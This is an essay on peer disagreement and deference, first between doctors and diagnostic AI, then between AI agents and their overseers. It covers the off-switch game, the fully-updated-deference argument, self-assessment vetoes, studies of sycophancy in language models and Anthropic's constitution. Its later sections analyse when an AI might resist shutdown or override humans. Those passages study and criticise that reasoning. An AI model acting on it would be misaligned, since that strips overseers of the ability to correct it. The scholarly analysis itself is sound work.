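Kempt and Nagel defend the rule by arguing that two doctors can exchange reasons, persuade each other and share responsibility for the result, but a doctor can't argue a machine out of its diagnosis. They imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. He disagrees with her but dies before the two doctors can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

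Defenders of equal weight say that a dead peer's opinion should change your credence as much as a living one's. This is compatible with Kempt and Nagel's argument if equal weight is about belief and their argument is about action. The physician may conclude that her colleague was probably right and still need to justify a treatment to her patient. Kempt and Nagel's argument therefore gives a stronger reason not to act on an unexplained verdict than not to believe it.

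### A thousand scans

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 scans. The doctor is right 85 per cent of the time and the system 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 765 cases and both wrong in 15. They disagree in the other 220, where the system is right 135 times and the doctor 85 times. When they disagree, the doctor's credence in her own answer should therefore fall to 85/220, or about 0.39.

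Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, another doctor reads the 220 disputed scans. If this third reader is also right 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, she settles 187 of them correctly.

| Rule | Correct diagnoses | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor always overrules the system | 850 | 0 |
| The doctor always defers to the system | 900 | 0 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 952 | 220 |

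The third reader is less accurate than the system but still improves the result, because a diagnosis is now wrong only if at least two of the three judges are wrong. The doctor could also overrule the system selectively. She is right in only 39 per cent of the disagreements overall, so to do better than 900 she would have to pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half the time.

The third reader has to be good at the disputed scans, which are likely to be harder than average. If she is right in only 61 per cent of them, the rule does no better than deferring to the system. With these figures, a system that was right more than about 97 per cent of the time would outweigh both doctors. If it were right 98 per cent of the time, the rule would give about 972 correct diagnoses, eight fewer than the system alone.

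Shared errors reduce the gain even if each reader's overall reliability stays the same. In the table, the doctor stays at 85 per cent and the system at 90, and the third reader is assumed to still settle 85 per cent of the disagreements correctly.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | System right | Correct diagnoses with a third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (independent errors) | 220 | 135 | 952 |
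| 65 | 120 | 85 | 917 |
| 90 | 70 | 60 | about 900 |

In the last row, the hospital pays for 70 extra readings and gains nothing. When the doctor and the system make the same mistake, they agree, so the scan never reaches the third reader. She may also make some of the same mistakes they do, which would reduce the gain further.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the rule that a physician should consult another doctor when she and an AI system disagree and the disagreement is unexplained. They argue that she has to justify relying on agreement as much as rejecting dissent, since she and the system may have reached the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. They think an unexplained agreement would therefore call for another doctor too. The hospital would then need another doctor for every scan, and using AI would make diagnosis slower. They regard this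 as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

The less the doctor's and the system's errors overlap, the more their agreement is worth. If their errors are independent, they are right in 765 of the 780 cases where they agree, or 98 per cent. If they share 90 errors, they are right in 840 of 930, or 90 per cent, no better than the system alone. So Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can be poor confirmation. But asking a third doctor about every scan would not necessarily help. With independent errors, when a third reader disagrees with both the doctor and the system, the odds are 9 to 1 that she is wrong. Her reading would be useful only if she pointed out something the others had missed. A hospital could instead check a sample of the agreements to find out how often both are wrong.

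### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers what a doctor should do with her own reasons once she knows that an AI system is more reliable than she is. On a view he calls AI preemptionism, the system's verdict should replace her reasons. He prefers what he calls a total-evidence view, on which she should add the verdict to her own reasons as a weighty one. That name comes from a debate about authorities, not from Kelly's account of peers.

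The argument for replacing one's own judgement with the AI's is based on track record. In the worked example, the doctor gets 900 diagnoses right by always deferring, and whenever she prefers her own reading without a special reason, she is probably wrong. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski makes a similar argument about human authorities.

Lange thinks the standard objections to this argument are stronger when the authority is a machine. Any authority can overlook something a less expert person knows, but people may be so impressed by a system's success that they assume it has taken everything into account. A human expert facing a question beyond her expertise may hesitate or contradict herself, whereas a system may show no such signs. A doctor who abandons her own reasoning to accept a system's unexplained verdict is left with a conclusion she doesn't understand.

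He therefore recommends deferring by default, but withholding or reconsidering deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

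The fourth condition is consistent with the arithmetic. Suppose the system reports a disease and the doctor disagrees, so that her credence that the system is right should be 0.61. She then sees a blood test that the system did not have, with a result three times as likely in a patient without the disease as in one with it. Her credence that the system is right should fall to about 0.35, a change she would not make if she had let the system's verdict replace her own reasons.

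The other conditions are harder to apply. Lange doesn't say how close two records must be to count as comparable. If an 85 per cent record is close enough to a 90 per cent one, the doctor's own disagreement might satisfy the third condition, and she would have to reconsider all 220 disputed cases. Otherwise, her disagreement is irrelevant to that condition. The conditions also don't determine what she should believe after she stops deferring, so she needs something like Elga's rule for that. If none of the conditions holds, she defers, and the result is the same as if the verdict had replaced her reasons.

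Lange concedes that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy, continual checks and some way for users to notice when a condition applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest, provided that researchers have tested them rigorously in clinics and doctors can question unusual results.

### Disagreements about treatment

A later test may show whether a patient had a disease, but doctors may never find out which treatment would have been best. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in an article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines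 don't settle which option is better.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that all three rules misdescribe such a case. Each assumes that someone has to resolve the disagreement, that one party's authority should decide it, and that agreement would have been unproblematic. They recommend first finding out what the disagreement is about. The two may have different evidence, if PE-TER relies mainly on the scan while Dr Parker has also seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's worries about bleeding. Both may take the earlier bleeding into account but give it different weight. The disagreement may also be about values, since one recommendation avoids the risk of a dangerous clot and the other avoids the risk of a dangerous bleed. A doctor and a system can also agree on the treatment while relying on different evidence.

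How Dr Parker should respond depends on why she and PE-TER disagree. If PE-TER lacks evidence that she has, its past accuracy is a weaker reason to follow it, as Lange's fourth condition implies. If they differ about how likely a bleed is, data on similar patients may favour the system. If they agree on both risks but differ about which is worse, the system's accuracy is irrelevant, and she should ask the patient which is worse.

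Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might decide on a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. That could be the best treatment, but lying between the two recommendations does not make it so. They also note that consulting another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that the other doctor might recommend something different again.

They conclude that medicine should not have a standard protocol for all such disagreements. This seems right for treatment, where the disagreements vary widely. It is less convincing for a screening programme that processes thousands of similar scans, because the hospital can measure how a fixed rule performs and change it if the results are poor.

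### How people use AI advice

People can give a system too little weight or too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

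Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. Experienced national-security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' effect appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not seen any.

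Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, an AI system 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Combinations tended to outperform both people and the system when people were the better of the two, and to do worse than the system alone when it was better. People who are good at a task are probably also better at recognising when to overrule the system.

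In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own information. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of that information when the two were related, so they misjudged what they could infer from agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

More recent trials suggest that how doctors and systems work together matters. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Some used a chatbot that gave its own diagnosis and then set out where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent if the chatbot gave its diagnosis first and 82 per cent if they gave theirs first, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources. The chatbot alone scored 90 per cent. The three-point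 difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives little evidence on whether Kempt and Nagel's requirement that doctors diagnose first makes them more or less accurate. Written cases also leave out what Dr Parker learned by seeing her patient.

Doctors may also follow bad advice from an AI system. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. One group could consult correct chatbot advice on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The trial shows that trained doctors can miss a system's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers inserted far more errors than a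 good system would make.

The largest recent trial, MASAI, tested a different division of labour. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a system rated each scan's risk, and usually only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. In earlier results, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for ordinary screening, with no more false alarms. The system's ratings directed a second radiologist to the scans most likely to need one, without requiring a disagreement first or overruling anyone.

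Any rule that depends on a human check also depends on doctors keeping their skills. Kempt and Nagel expect their rule to preserve those skills because physicians still make the initial diagnosis, and Lange makes a similar claim for his account. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, the endoscopists found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. But if regular use of AI does weaken doctors' judgement, a third reader who was once right 85 per cent of the time may no longer be accurate enough to improve on the system.

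## Whether an AI system should discount its own judgement

When a doctor and a scan-reading system disagree, the doctor usually decides what happens next. An AI agent that can run code, send messages or spend money may be able to act on its own decision without anyone's agreement. Its developers therefore have to decide how it should respond when a person, or a program that checks its work, disagrees with its judgement.

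Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers concludes that an old database is no longer in use and prepares to delete it. An engineer tells it to stop. The agent can leave the database alone without lowering its credence that the database is unused. (For a machine, a credence can be the probability it uses in choosing what to do.) It could also lower its credence to a half and still delete the database, if it could easily restore a copy. The equal-weight view is about the agent's credence, while proposals for keeping AI systems under human control are often about its actions, and some would have the agent stop even if it had no doubt that the database was unused.

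### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, which stands for anything that bypasses the human, such as disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

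If the human always makes the choice that is better for her, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, because she will allow the act if it is good for her and prevent it if it is bad. If the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result with the theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

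Real people make mistakes. Suppose an act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the robot waits and the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she will block some good acts and allow some bad ones, so the expected value is

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good.

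| Robot's credence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10*e* | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |

In each row, the limit on the human's error rate equals the robot's own chance of being wrong. So when a good act gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should let the human decide only if she is less likely to be mistaken than it is. Larger possible losses favour letting her decide. If a bad act would lose 100 instead of 10, a robot with a credence of 0.95 that the act is good should defer to anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

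A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the human is less likely to make a mistake when more depends on her choice. They assume that the robot's estimate of the act's value is normally distributed, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is then

*σ*² × *k* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *k* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act if it is slightly more valuable, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the act's value. If her choices had nothing to do with that value, *k* would be zero, and the robot would have no more reason to leave its switch alone than to leave it exposed to lightning.

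The model also implies that a machine should sometimes not defer. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her an off switch, because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and she doesn't. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no information about what people want can't identify anything useful to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from what that person communicates. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain about those preferences, though uncertainty may not be enough.

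### Fully updated deference

The robot waits because it can learn something from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if it could learn this in another way, it might disable its off switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, raised the objection in response to CHAI, the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

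Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 that the act is good, and the human errs one time in ten. Waiting for her is worth 5. But the robot could instead study how people behave for a month and learn with 98 per cent accuracy whether the act is good. Studying and then acting on the result is worth 5.3, after subtracting 0.5 for the delay. If the human is about to switch the robot off, the robot therefore has a reason to stop her until it has finished studying. If the result is favourable, the robot's credence will rise to about 0.99, and it should then overrule anyone who errs more than about 1.3 per cent of the time.

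The robot may remain uncertain however much it studies. But if nothing can reduce that uncertainty, the robot will act on an average of the remaining possibilities, much as if it had a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it has a reason from the start to resist being switched off.

This would be harmless if the robot ended up knowing what people want. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is and can learn it from us, but however much it learned about colours, it would not learn that we don't want the paperclips.

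Defenders of Russell's approach reply that such an AI has the wrong starting assumptions. If the possibilities it started with included what people really want, and it learned correctly from the evidence, it would end up with a good idea of what they want. People who switched it off would then be making a mistake by their own standards. If it ends up wrong, either it started with the wrong possibilities or it reasoned badly, and an AI built in some other way could have the same faults.

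I think this reply is right about the cause, but it doesn't remove the problem. People want an off switch mainly as protection against a system with wrong assumptions or bad reasoning, and by the reply's own account, uncertainty won't provide that protection once the system has finished learning. Uncertainty could still be useful until then, which may be a long time because people's values are hard to learn.

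### Doubting the 0.95

In these calculations, the robot takes its credence as given and considers only whether the human is likely to do better. On the equal-weight view, the credence itself is open to doubt. Under Elga's rule, the robot has to set aside its reasoning about this act and estimate how often it is right when it is this confident and such a person disagrees.

Suppose tests show that when the robot has a credence of 0.95 that an act is good, it is right only 70 per cent of the time. It should then wait for anyone who errs less than 30 per cent of the time, not only for people who err less than 5 per cent of the time. The correction matters even more after someone has objected. If a person who errs 10 per cent of the time tells the robot to stop, its credence that the act is good should fall to about 0.68 if it starts from 0.95, but to about 0.21 if it starts from 0.7.

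This kind of doubt can remain after the robot has studied all the evidence. The argument about fully updated deference assumes that more evidence brings the robot closer to the truth, but a robot with a fault in its reasoning may become more confident of a mistake as it studies. It is then in the position of Christensen's man in the low-oxygen chamber. An outsider's objection is evidence of a fault that further study by the same method might not reveal.

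Equal weight won't guarantee that a system defers, though. If its record shows that it is usually right when people object, then under the same rule it should trust itself. For a drastic act that nobody has tried, there may be no relevant record. And if the system and its overseers disagree about many questions of value, each may count the other's answers as mistakes, as Ann and Beth do. The rule also corrects only beliefs, so it can help a system that wants to do what people want but has misjudged what that is. A system that only wanted paperclips could accurately judge how likely people were to object and still go ahead.

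### When the self-assessment is the worse judge

Developers can also build a system to judge its own work and discard whatever fails. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this can make the system worse, even when its self-assessment is generally reliable. In his example, an agent examines some software and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no specific error but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, but the warning is misleading in this case. Under a rule that Agolli calls the veto, the agent must give up its correct conclusion.

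The best defence of the veto is that warnings are usually right, so an agent that can't tell the misleading ones from the others should heed them all. Lasonen-Aarnio criticises people who ignore reliable warnings on similar grounds. Agolli replies that an AI agent may be able to tell some of them apart. The process that keeps or drops the agent's conclusions could use an internal signal of whether the agent's reasoning was sound, while the process that judges those conclusions can't access it.

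He works this out for 1,000 conclusions that drew a warning, 900 of them unsound and 100 sound. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and dropping either scores 0. The signal is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. The self-assessment has no access to the signal and uses a different clue, such as a rough check of one of the inferences. It approves 60 conclusions, of which 40 are sound.

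| Conclusions the agent keeps | Sound | Unsound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Those the self-assessment approves | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Those with the signal that it also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The self-assessment is correct on 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, only 20 more than the 900 it would get right by rejecting everything. The veto affects only the 101 conclusions that the agent would keep and the self-assessment rejects. Of these, 57 are sound, so the self-assessment is wrong about most of them, and imposing the veto lowers the score from 50 to 37.

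Elga's rule gives the same result. An agent that knew the self-assessment was right in only 44 of those 101 cases would have no reason to use it to decide them.

The result depends on the scoring, as Agolli acknowledges. The veto would do better if the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were more than about 1.3 times the reward for keeping a sound one. If the penalty were twice the reward, the agent would score 5 without the veto and 36 with it. Where a false alarm is much more harmful than a missed one, a designer could reasonably choose the veto even with Agolli's figures.

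Agolli does not think the agent should ignore its self-assessment. Of the 101 disputed conclusions, 44 are unsound, compared with 1 of the 39 that have both the signal and a favourable self-assessment. Suppose that reporting an unsound conclusion also loses 1 point, reporting a sound one gains 1, and checking a conclusion before reporting it loses 0.2. Reporting all the disputed conclusions unchecked would be worth 13 points, and checking them first would be worth 36.8. For the 39 with a favourable self-assessment, checking would lower the value from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps using the disputed conclusions in its own work but has them checked before anyone else relies on them. An adverse assessment could also be a good reason to mark a finding as contested or to delay an irreversible step.

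A second example shows why a designer can't tell what to repair from the disagreement alone. An auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, because two entries in its ledger have the same identifier. But different payments in this ledger can share an identifier, so the agent's self-assessment is right to rate the conclusion as unsupported. Here the agent should give up its conclusion, although the conflict looks the same as in the software case. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could therefore make it worse. The agent might learn to drop good conclusions, or to approve whatever it concludes when it assesses itself. Agolli recommends giving the self-assessment access to the signal while preserving its own checks.

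No current system is known to fit Agolli's model. He cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which a simple program that read a language model's internal states detected the model's errors better than asking the model did. On one set of questions, the program scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, similarly found that the probabilities inside a model track whether its answer is correct, while its stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. Both results are about whether an answer is correct, but Agolli's argument needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Nobody has yet measured such a signal, or shown that it would still guide a model after a credible warning.

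### How language models respond to disagreement

Today's language models do not weigh disagreement as any of these theories recommend. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them another model's answer and accuracy. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could vary its answer and stated accuracy. They also varied whether a model could see its own first answer when making its final choice. Their main results are for Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google.

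When the adviser disagreed and the model could not see its first answer, the model changed its answer 85 per cent of the time. Its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem would justify, compared with 1.095 times when the adviser agreed.

When there are only two possible answers, a model that trusts the adviser's stated accuracy should switch to the adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own is lower than that accuracy. The table compares this rule with what the model did when it could not see its first answer.

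| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian would switch if its confidence was below | The model usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.96 |

The researchers told the model that its adviser was right 50 per cent of the time on questions with two answers, which is no better than a coin toss. The model should have ignored the advice completely. Instead, it usually gave up answers it held with a confidence of 0.7, even though its confidence before receiving advice was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

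Yet across all kinds of advice, the same model changed its first answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden and only 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rate fell from 85 per cent with the answer hidden to 39 per cent with it visible. Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence by about 0.21, although this gave it no new information about the city. When the researchers presented an obviously wrong answer to an easy question as the model's own, the model usually corrected it, so it was not merely copying.

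Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment to visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the same oversensitivity to opposing advice in GPT-4o. They could not test o1-preview for the latter because its internal probabilities were not available. All these models are now old. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six more recent open-weight models and found that they were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if a user had written it made the model's confidence more accurate. On the equal-weight view, who gave an answer should matter only as a guide to how reliable it is.

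Experiments with several models suggest that they are also poor at telling good opposition from bad. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that a unanimous wrong answer from other models did much more harm than a unanimous correct answer did good. This may be partly because the other models gave no reasons. A bare answer can lower a model's confidence in a correct conclusion without helping it solve a problem it had failed. But reasons do not always help. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which a model kept its answer after seeing others' answers but changed it after reading their reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

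A model's tendency to keep its own answer may protect it from such mistakes. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites Ni and Zou's finding that hiding a model's earlier answer nearly doubles how often it adopts a wrong majority's answer. It also cites Huang's work, where showing a model a correct derivation helped it keep a correct answer, while showing it a faulty one made it less likely to accept a proper correction. Keeping an answer therefore helps only when the original reasoning was good, the point on which Kelly and his critics disagree.

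Training a model to stand firm can make it worse at learning from evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models give up a correct answer because a user says, without evidence, that another is right, with how often they correct a wrong answer after seeing a relevant reference note. Before any extra training, four small open-weight models gave up correct answers 17 to 74 per cent of the time on average, and used the notes to correct wrong ones 54 to 64 per cent of the time.

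The researchers then trained the models to resist unsupported pressure. On a fact-checking test, the model Llama 3.1 8B gave in about 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected mistakes about 50 points less often when it saw good evidence. Training for both abilities at once worked better, but the two still did not improve together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and test. Ma and colleagues found that much the same components inside a model drive both kinds of change, which may be why it is hard to alter one without the other. Larger models may be easier to train selectively.

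So telling these models to trust themselves more, or less, would not be enough. A model that gives up its view whenever someone objects is also little use to the person who asked. A model that discounts its own judgement should still report its impression, just as a diner who has lost confidence in her sum should still say what figure she got.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company aims to give its Claude models. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and compares Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. But it makes an exception for the current period of AI development, when Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". This requirement generally takes priority over Claude's other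 ethical values.

The exception applies to Claude's actions rather than its beliefs. If a person with the proper authority tells Claude to stop, it should not resist or try to evade the instruction. Anthropic adds that this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic, and that Claude should act ethically if one of the company's more specific guidelines would require something unethical. Claude can therefore say it disagrees, or decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, without undermining oversight.

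Some of the document's reasons support modesty. Training is still far from perfect, so a Claude model could have harmful values or mistaken views. It may have a limited understanding of its situation, and people may try to persuade it that harmful behaviour is justified. A model that takes this higher-order evidence seriously should be less confident of any argument for resisting its overseers, and more suspicious if the argument seems compelling.

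Modesty can't be the only reason, because the request applies even when Claude is confident, and its confidence might be justified. The document also says that people need to be able to find and correct a model's faults, and that human oversight may be critical while they develop other safeguards. This reason depends on what people can verify, not on how likely Claude is to be wrong, so a model with good judgement could accept it without trusting its own judgement any less.

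An example shows how the two reasons differ. Suppose 100 AI systems are each confident that they should override their overseers in some emergency. Ninety have good values and are right 95 per cent of the time. Ten have a hidden flaw and are right 20 per cent of the time. An override gains 1 if the system is right and loses 10 if it is wrong.

| | Systems | Expected value per system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
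| Good values | 90 | 0.45 | 40.5 |
| Hidden flaw | 10 | −7.8 | −78 |
| All | 100 | −0.375 | −37.5 |

A system that knew it was one of the ninety would do some good by acting. But if people can't tell the good systems from the flawed ones, they do better with a rule that none of them may act. A good system that cares about people's safety has a reason to support the rule, even though it gives up the 40.5 that the good systems would have gained. People could avoid that loss if they could identify the flawed systems, so this reason for deference should weaken as verification improves. The reason based on modesty should weaken as a system builds up a record of being right.

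Anthropic accepts that caution has drawbacks. It wants Claude to respect oversight even when this seems to conflict with Claude's other values, and it admits that rules can produce poor results when applied rigidly to situations they don't suit. It also expects that parts of its current thinking may later look misguided, or even deeply wrong. But it does not want Claude to be cautious in everything, hedging every statement and refusing whenever there is doubt.

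Keeping caution within those limits may be difficult. According to the document itself, training a model in a narrow habit can change its behaviour much more widely. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person it was talking to. A critic could expect training in deference to have similarly broad effects. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, reports that some AI forecasting agents, including one based on Claude Opus 4.6, are too cautious, and raises the possibility that training against overconfidence is partly to blame. His examples are rare, however, and concern forecasts rather than oversight.

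Critics can also object that the overseers may be the worse judges. The toddler in the car is an extreme case, but a company that sells an AI system has its own interests, and Anthropic says commercial success is central to its mission. If Claude's judgement became much better than its overseers', the off-switch game would support letting it act. But Claude would have to make that comparison itself, using the judgement in question, and a flawed system could make it just as confidently.

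The request might also fail where people need it most, because a model with seriously harmful values might ignore the document or follow it only while someone was watching. Written reasons for deference are most useful for a model whose values are mostly good but mistaken in some way, since it may care enough about people to let them correct it.

Asking an AI system to discount its own judgement is easier to justify when it is told to stop than when it is told to do something harmful. People can usually restart a system that they wrongly stopped, but may be unable to undo harm it has done. However, an agent that is shutting off a gas leak or treating a patient could do great harm by stopping halfway, and a bias towards the status quo could hide that harm.
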